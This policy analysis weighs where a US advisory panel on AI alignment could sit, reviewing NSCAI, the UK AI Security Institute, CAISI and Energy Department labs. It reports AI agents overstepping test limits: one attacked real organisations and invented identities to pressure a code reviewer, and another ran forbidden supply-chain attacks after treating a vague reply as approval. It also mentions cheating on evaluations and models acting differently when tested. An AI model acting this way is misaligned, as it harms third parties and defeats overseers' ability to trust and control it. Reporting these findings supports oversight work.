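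The final report also discusses human control, mostly of weapons. The fourth chapter calls for working with allies and competitors to reduce the strategic risks of autonomous weapons. The Batch notes that the commission supported developing fully autonomous weapons, provided they are used only when commanders authorize them in accordance with international law. This condition covers permission before an attack, not control of a system once it is running. None of the 16 chapter summaries in NSCAI's *The Final Report* mentions alignment or loss of control by name.

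The mandate is part of the explanation. Congress asked how to advance AI, and the commissioners responded with a "strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era". The central message of NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* is that America is "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Half the chapters in the commission's report are about winning the technology competition. But the mandate did not rule out alignment, since it covered military risks and the future evolution of AI.

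The commissioners had heard of the alignment problem. In October 2020 three organizations concerned with AI risk sent them a joint comment, which the Future of Life Institute (2020) published. One was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on making AI systems "provably beneficial". The groups agreed with the commission that AI could transform national security and urged it to think broadly and sometimes unconventionally.

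The state of the technology probably mattered at least as much as the mandate. In early 2021 the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which could write fluent text but did not carry out long tasks on computers by itself. Commissioners could reasonably worry less about a system escaping its operators, which seemed a distant prospect, than about an image classifier failing in combat, which was an immediate risk. The influence of the members is harder to judge. The commission described itself as a group of technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academic leaders. A group with several alignment researchers might have given alignment a chapter, but with the same mandate and models to study, it probably would not have made alignment the main theme.

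Congress could write the expertise it wants into the law instead of relying on luck. U.S. Congress (2023) required the outside members of its later commission on biotechnology to be recognized experts in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy. A similar clause for an alignment body would need to specify research on alignment and control, because "expert in AI" would admit many people who have never worked on either.

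### The lawsuit over secrecy

For more than a year the commission met in private and published no notices, agendas or minutes. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties research group, asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did nothing more, and EPIC sued two weeks later. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate disclosure because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

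EPIC then won the first of two rulings on December 3, 2019, when Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2019) that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. That law covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had made the commission one. The same defense act exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission but not NSCAI. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes the judge's complaint that the government was inviting him not to read the law literally.

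The government next argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, and that the commission therefore did not have to open its meetings under FACA. McFadden rejected this on June 1, 2020. The Freedom of Information Act defines an agency more broadly than FACA, whose borrowed definition courts have limited to bodies with substantial independent authority. The commission could not make binding decisions or compel evidence, so it was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and an advisory committee under FACA. Congress had also not exempted the commission from FACA, either when it created the commission or when it extended the commission's life.

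The government also argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees, who are covered by FACA's exemption for all-federal committees. McFadden found that they were temporary, because their jobs would end with the commission, and intermittent, because they had no regular schedule. He ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records.

If Congress gave members of a standing body permanent posts with regular part-time hours, the government could argue that FACA did not apply, and McFadden's reasoning would be less help to anyone who sued. But he warned, quoting an appeals court, that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if short-term private advisers counted as permanent staff. Drafters who want open meetings would be wise to require them in the statute, and any exemption from FACA would also need to be written into it.

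The rulings quickly changed what the public could see. The commission started handing over records in January 2020. It held its first public meeting on July 20, seven weeks after the second ruling (EPIC, *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting*, 2020). EPIC (2020) pointed out that one of the released documents, an early 2019 guide to best practices for advisory commissions, contained no recommendations on transparency or public participation. By the time of the final report, the commission had held five public plenaries totaling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages in response to information requests, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment.

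In their preface, the commissioners call transparency one of their two guiding principles. They describe the commission as a federal advisory committee but don't mention that the government had disputed that status in court. Openness does not seem to have delayed the commission's work, since it met its March 2021 deadline, and it could still withhold classified material. Its experience weakens the claim that a cleared body needs a blanket exemption from FACA, though a panel that spent most of its time on secret systems would have to close many more of its meetings.

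### Members' commercial interests

Executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sat on the commission, as Inside Defense reported when Congress and the two departments named the members. All four companies sell computing services, and the commission recommended large new investments in AI research, a national research infrastructure and rapid adoption of AI across the Defense Department. Critics could fairly ask whether these executives were advising the government to buy their employers' services.

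The chair, Schmidt, drew the sharpest criticism. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he had invested in AI companies while he led the commission, and his spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules. Section 1051 made the commissioners federal employees, and federal ethics law generally bars employees from official matters that affect their own finances. But its strictest rules apply to particular contracts, cases and companies, and usually do not cover broad advice to spend more on AI, so Schmidt could have made the investments while following the rules. Intermittent advisers also tend to file their financial disclosures confidentially, so outsiders cannot check whether they complied.

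It is hard to show that these interests changed the result. Members from universities and the national security agencies voted for the same report, and many officials with no shares in AI companies also wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. Such interests would be a bigger problem on an alignment body, which might have to judge a particular company's model. An executive from that company would have to step aside, and an executive from its main rival might have to as well. A body that drew a third of its members from developers could be short of members for its most important cases.

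### From a temporary commission to a standing body

Members of a temporary commission know when their work will end, so unlike members of a permanent panel, they have no future budget to protect and no need to stay on good terms with an agency for the sake of the next study. This may explain some of NSCAI's bluntness about the government's lack of preparation. A standing body with the same members and powers could be more cautious.

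A temporary commission also loses time starting up and cannot update its advice after it closes. This one did not meet until March 2019, seven months after its statute was signed in August 2018. It closed in October 2021, about a year before ChatGPT popularized language models, and left nobody responsible for revising its advice on testing. A permanent panel could have revisited the subject as models became able to use computers and act on their own.

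The commission never had to investigate a particular failure, tell an agency that a system it prized was unsafe, or persuade a company to hand over the logs of a model that had broken out of a test. Its record therefore does not show how long officials and developers would keep cooperating with a panel that did these things. The experience of bodies that test models year after year is more relevant to that question.

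## The UK AI Security Institute as a working model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced AI models before their release since the winter of 2023. Its staff are government employees, so it is not strictly a cleared advisory body. But they work with models that the public cannot use, brief the Prime Minister and publish much of what they find. Developers have kept working with AISI after it reported serious faults in their models.

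### How Britain built it

In 2023 the British government created the Frontier AI Taskforce with about £100 million in start-up money, which the CAISI+ memo later used as a benchmark. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. Between October 2023 and February 2024, it hired 23 researchers and recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford. By May it had a technical team of more than 30 and had announced an office in San Francisco. AISI's job advertisements have required basic background checks, with higher clearance for some posts, which is less strict than requiring Top Secret clearance for every member.

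In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse and closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

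On his first day as Prime Minister in July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished the science ministry that housed the institute, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the functions that moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and his ministers. The same reorganization created an AI Taskforce to lead the government's AI strategy and pursue the technology's benefits for growth. In September, Jade Leung, previously the institute's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two posts give the institute a short route to the Prime Minister, but they tie one of its leaders to a team whose job includes promoting AI.

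On cybersecurity, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute measures what models can do, and the NCSC tells organizations how to protect themselves. For less visible cooperation with allies, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* provides for sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

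### Private findings and public tools

The institute gets access to models through agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, as Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). For some tests, developers let it turn off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It works with them to find and fix weaknesses before a model is widely used, so the companies learn about many problems well before the public does.

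Ministers also get early notice. In December 2026 the institute published a test of OpenAI's newest model. The Prime Minister had spoken about human control of AI the day before, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that he had seen the findings before he spoke. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. The public could read this advice because he chose to release it, which another Prime Minister might not have done.

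The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, combined results from many tests over two years. Testers had needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. They could still get past the protections of every system they tested. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, the former science ministry, states that the trends report was not meant to recommend policy. Leaving out recommendations may make unwelcome evidence easier to publish, but officials must then decide for themselves how to respond.

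The institute also gives away many of its tools. It released Inspect, a software framework for testing language models, in April 2024 and ControlArena, a library for experiments on keeping AI agents under control, in October 2025. Its Alignment Project chose its first 60 research grants in February 2026, when total funding, including money from partners, reached £27 million. Outside researchers can use the tools and compete for the grants without joining the government, which partly offsets the secrecy of the institute's sensitive tests.

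### What it published in 2026

The institute's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show how much technical detail the institute is willing to release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

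A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also solved a second simulated network, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six on the first network could be chance, but the success on the second is further evidence of improvement. The institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months in November. But only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved almost all of them, so the institute was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best systems.

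The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, with stronger defenses and no planted route for an attacker. The NCSC helped review the network's security design, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run. The test still had no human defenders, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Even so, the April result was out of date within eight months, and a panel that met only in the summer, as JASON does, would have trouble keeping up.

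The August report is more unusual because it describes a failure in the institute's own work. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. The models had live internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer into approving it. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

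Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The institute has not established when the agents understood that their targets were real.

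The institute published this account a week after it discovered the problem. It named the models and admitted its own mistakes, including open internet access and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The technical report is 35 pages long, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The institute told GitHub, the platform the agents had used, before publishing, and planned an outside review by METR. In October it published an account of its security changes and of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post, said the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". That criticism is fair, but few government offices would have disclosed so much about their own error so quickly.

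In September the institute reported on its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it ran entirely in simulation, again with the cyber filters off. The model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It still did so occasionally after the institute made the limits explicit in the instructions. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. The main limitation, according to the institute, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently.

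Publication was especially useful here because OpenAI had given a more favorable account. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, it described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Both findings could be correct, since the company and the institute tested different situations. The card also covered independent tests with simulated attacks of this kind, but OpenAI left them out of its launch announcement, as Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells software security.

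### Who chose the questions

Ministers set the institute's broad remit, and its staff appear to choose most of the individual studies. The institute published its own research agenda in May 2025. It worked on loss of control before it was renamed and has continued to do so. In August 2024 it announced research on how a developer could argue that a system is safe, focusing on loss of control and autonomy. A month after it was renamed, it set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control, and in April 2025 it released a test of whether models can copy themselves without help. Its staff have since examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research and how well companies monitor their own AI agents.

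The events of the summer of 2026 show how a testing body can find a problem nobody asked it to study. The July runs were meant to measure hacking skill. When agents began deceiving real people, the institute treated the episode as an alignment problem as well as a security breach and started checking past tests for similar behavior. In its September study of GPT-6 Astra, it drew on earlier incidents to look for this kind of misconduct directly. Published accounts mention no minister who requested the change of direction. An advisory panel without a laboratory would probably have learned of the problem later, from someone else's report.

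Ministers have recently given the institute more assignments. The Prime Minister wants it to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami. Testers know a lot about what such standards should require, but the institute may later have to judge whether its own standards work. The institute would also find it harder to present its tests as neutral evidence if its name were on the policy.

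### Law, consent and ministerial control

No Act of Parliament establishes the institute or gives it a right to inspect models. The government has announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would address loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a private member's bill in Parliament to ban superintelligent AI, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

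Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that a law would have taken time to write. The institute was testing models within months of its creation, and developers have since let it work with their filters off, which a company might resist if it faced a regulator. There is little public sign that the institute has softened its findings, though its reliance on goodwill could tempt it to. OpenAI still gave it an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after two critical reports about OpenAI's models in August and September.

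Developers' consent has not always been enough to give the institute access. The Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By October 12, 2026, the institute had resumed testing, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The interruption is strong evidence that voluntary access is fragile, since the institute had no legal right to the models and the UK government did not control the companies.

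Ministers can also change the institute's position in government. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random, and industry estimates in Raconteur's report suggested that the July changes could take up six months. In defense of the move, Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* notes that AI policy now has a stronger base at the center of government, and the December findings did reach the Prime Minister promptly, which supports that view. But the institute's influence now depends heavily on one politician's interest in it, and a successor could move it again or close it without Parliament having to repeal any law.

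The institute's work has narrowed less than critics of its shift from safety to security say. Ministers excluded bias, and cyber tests account for much of its best-known work in 2026. But since the renaming it has also studied how chatbots inform voters, when models flatter their users and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. Alignment research did even better, receiving the 60 grants a year after the renaming. For a US body, "security" may be a politically safer label that leaves room for alignment, though it offers less protection to research on fairness or free expression.

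Even if Parliament fixed the legal position, models might still behave differently when tested. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates and compares six ways of governing AI, including the institute, and argues that disclosure becomes less useful when a model can detect a test and change its behavior. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, and he presents the pattern as a hypothesis. The institute's own work gives the hypothesis some support. In April 2026 an agent inside one of its closed test environments worked out which organization was running it, and in July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Wider access to models would help testers, but they would still need better ways to tell whether a model is behaving naturally.

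### What would not carry over to the United States

Britain has few bodies with a strong claim to test frontier AI, and they sit close together. The institute can ask the NCSC to review a test design and then take the result to the Prime Minister. In the United States, expertise and secrets are spread across the Commerce, Energy and Defense departments and many intelligence agencies, each with its own leadership and budget. An American version of the institute would have to negotiate for information that the British one can get from a few colleagues.

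The separation of powers would also change the design of a US institute. A British Prime Minister can usually reorganize ministries without new legislation, and normally has a majority in Parliament if a law is necessary. A US President cannot abolish a department that Congress created, and Congress controls funding. A US institute with its own statute would therefore be harder to move or shut down than AISI. It would also take longer to set up and would answer to congressional committees that might disagree with the White House about what it should study.

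Britain and the United States also classify information differently. Britain has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, and most government work falls into the lowest, which staff can handle after basic checks. All three US levels require a clearance, and US law treats nuclear-weapon data as secret from the moment someone creates it. The British institute's published tests concentrate on cyber, chemical and biological risks. An American body that also tested models' knowledge of nuclear weapons would need the Energy Department's approval and facilities, and would probably release much less.

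A close American copy of AISI, staffed by federal employees, would fall outside FACA. That makes the British design easier to transfer to CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, than to a panel of outside experts. A US body would also have a clear advantage over AISI, because most of the leading developers that AISI tests are American companies. The US government could require access by law, whereas the UK government has to rely on the consent of the companies and of the US government.

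## The record of the US civilian AI standards institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Its British counterpart dates from the same month. The US institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate AI companies. It has since been renamed twice. It already tests unreleased models and can do so in classified settings, so it is the most obvious civilian home for an advisory panel on alignment.

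### From safety institute to standards center

Under Biden, the institute issued draft guidelines for developers and ran a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart, according to a NIST list of its output. Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 gave the institute a role alongside the security agencies. It made the institute developers' main government contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. They were also to cover whether it could act maliciously on its own or automate the development of other dangerous models, which comes close to loss of control.

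The memorandum put the institute in charge of unclassified tests and divided classified tests by subject. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects government networks, was responsible for testing cyber capabilities, and the Energy Department for testing nuclear and radiological risks. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats together. The institute also had to report its findings to the President at least once a year, through the national security adviser. This gave a civilian office a regular channel to the White House, although a later President can change a memorandum much more easily than a statute.

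The office's future looked doubtful after the change of administration. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) covered unconfirmed reports of layoffs. The head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said such layoffs would severely damage the government's ability to study AI safety. The office survived, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said others had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

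CAISI remained industry's main contact and kept the lead on unclassified evaluations. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and left out autonomous behavior. A focus on "demonstrable" risks is awkward for alignment research, because a model may have a hidden goal that it has not yet acted on. His list includes "covert, malicious behavior" only in the AI systems of foreign adversaries. CAISI also gained the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

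By October 2026 the administration had renamed the office again. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same duties, with "SI" in place of "AI". Nearly all of the office's record since 2025 is under the older name, CAISI.

### Agreements and tests

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

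Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024. Its members come from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others. The taskforce addresses part of the problem that a cleared panel would face, since it involves people with access to different secrets in the same tests. It does not provide independent advice, because its members work for the agencies concerned.

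Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for a White House that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed its description of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models, so the agreements seem to have remained in effect.

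CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report from July, shows what the institute's staff can do. It covers a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. The evaluators judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks it was closer to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It also appeared to resist jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules, better than other Chinese open-weight models. But NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards anyway. Comparisons like these are useful, and an advisory panel without a laboratory would have trouble producing them.

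### The halt in publication

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, says the Journal relied on unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep evaluating models internally.

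The White House neither confirmed nor denied this. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda. On June 26, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the reported block. Both letters rely on press accounts, so they are evidence of concern in both parties but do not independently confirm the instruction.

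Later publications suggest that the halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on July 17. That month, CAISI and UK AISI also released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, whose safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Even the work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed, though. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study censorship and propaganda in these models and publish the results "as appropriate", but Khanna cited reports that such results no longer appeared.

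CAISI still publishes some of its work, although Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* stated without qualification in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. A NIST news list from the middle of that month opens with CAISI's new guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI, and CAISI also published work on foreign models after the reported halt. But no report on an American model seems to have appeared since June. An alignment body would most need reports on American models, since American companies build most of the leading ones.

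### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the pause, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on June 2. According to Budd's letter, the order requires the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also lets the NSA director decide when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers. The order gave CAISI none of these powers, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI still has a role in the administration's wider framework for testing models before deployment, according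 to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Developers take part voluntarily. If one of their models crosses the threshold, they make it available to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a group of critical infrastructure companies and others with early access. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

The order keeps classified cyber testing with the NSA, as Biden's memorandum did. Its benchmark measures what a model could do in an attack, but not whether the model would start one against its operators' wishes. A badly misaligned model with modest hacking skills could fall below the threshold, and the benchmark would not require the three agencies to examine it.

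In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the order on two grounds. The NSA director helps set the standard and also has the final say on whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The government has also published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The memo proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

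The first criticism is persuasive, because secrecy removes the outside scrutiny that would normally expose a bad test. The remedy only partly answers it. The research centers have secure facilities and are financially independent of the developers they would assess, but they depend on Defense Department contracts. They would therefore be better placed to find a technical error than to challenge a policy the department favored.

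The order also relies on CISA, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA may therefore end up with even more of the work than the order gives it.

### A panel attached to CAISI

The main advantage of placing the body at CAISI would be access to companies. CAISI's staff already receive unreleased models with their safeguards off, which few outside experts can obtain. But the agreements are with a government office, and a developer might refuse to show the same models to part-time advisers, especially any who had worked for a rival. CAISI would have to negotiate terms for the advisers' access. Access to classified information would be even harder to get, because members would need the consent of the agencies that run the classified benchmark to see its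 results.

If the panel came under FACA, a Commerce official would approve its agenda. That official could easily cite Lutnick's list of "demonstrable risks" to turn down a study of hidden goals. CAISI's staff have still covered some related topics while keeping to the list. They have written on their research blog about how AI agents cheat on evaluations, a form of misaligned behavior, and their guidance on incidents is relevant to loss of control.

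Congress could give advisers more freedom to raise issues by copying a panel that NIST already has. The Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, which originated in a 1987 law, has a statutory duty to identify emerging issues in its field. It reports every year to the commerce secretary, the NSA director and committees of Congress, among others. If an alignment board had similar duties, its members could identify a danger that CAISI's leaders had not asked about and report it to Congress.

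CAISI's recent history is a discouraging precedent for protecting advisers from dismissal. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, though Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. Advisers whom Lutnick could dismiss at will would have no more protection than these full-time directors had.

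Lutnick has also begun to share control of the center. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that he had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI with him, and that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

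Critics of the arrangement fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others expect it to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and an alignment panel under a similar arrangement could reach the President's advisers sooner but find it harder to publish a conclusion they disliked.

FACA's disclosure rules would give the panel somewhat more protection when publishing than CAISI's staff have, since CAISI apparently had to stop releasing evaluations when officials told it to. The Act's exemptions would still matter a great deal, because much of what members saw would be classified or commercially confidential. The panel would need CAISI's cooperation to produce a public version.

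### Expertise without authority

CAISI's best asset is its staff. Transformer reports a widespread view that the center has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models. Part-time advisers could ask such people to check a developer's claim or repeat an experiment. AI companies also seem to value the center. Budd called NIST's team a trusted resource for leading developers, and OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI shortly before the June halt. Industry approval is weaker evidence of quality than it may appear, because companies have reason to prefer a tester that cannot compel them to act.

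This expertise has had little effect on major decisions, at least in Transformer's account of the government's move to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models with export controls. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, but the tests seem to have mattered little in the struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders that decided the outcome. Transformer adds that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That comparison is suggestive at best, because the companies choose which findings to publish, and CAISI may have reported others privately.

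A panel at CAISI would also have to compete for the President's attention. The Associated Press reports that Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. That council already advises him directly, whereas a committee under a NIST office would not.

Limited funding is a more ordinary weakness. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times as much. A panel that met a few times a year would cost little, but its members would rely on CAISI's staff for technical work, and those staff already have many duties.

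Lawmakers have tried to give the center more money and a firmer legal basis. In February 2026, a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to write CAISI into law (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a separate bill that would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Either bill, if passed, would make it harder for a President to close CAISI. It would give an advisory panel less protection unless Congress also wrote in the panel's duties and fixed terms for its members.

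A statute would not remove the conflict in CAISI's mission. The center depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, acts as their main contact in government and defends them against foreign rules. A panel might have to tell it that one of these developers had lost control of a system. NIST's scientists can measure a company's product honestly even while their department promotes the industry. The GLM-5.2 report shows the quality of their work, but it concerned a foreign competitor, and nobody outside government can tell whether CAISI has been as frank about American models. On balance, CAISI would give a panel excellent technical support but little protection.

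Some members of Congress have noticed the same tension. Obernolte's bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or to a standalone agency within the department. Transformer's sources say lawmakers have also privately considered the State, Defense and Energy departments. Energy is appealing because it has its own national security facilities and an existing supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

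## Energy Department laboratories as a home

The Energy Department owns the laboratories that design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and these laboratories already have much of what a cleared panel at the Commerce Department would have to borrow. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress cites in its findings the department's 17 national laboratories, their more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the weapons program's classified computing. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, do most of the weapons research for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department. Many staff at the three laboratories hold clearances, and a developer could store a model's weights in the laboratories' secure buildings.

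### How weapons scientists check each other

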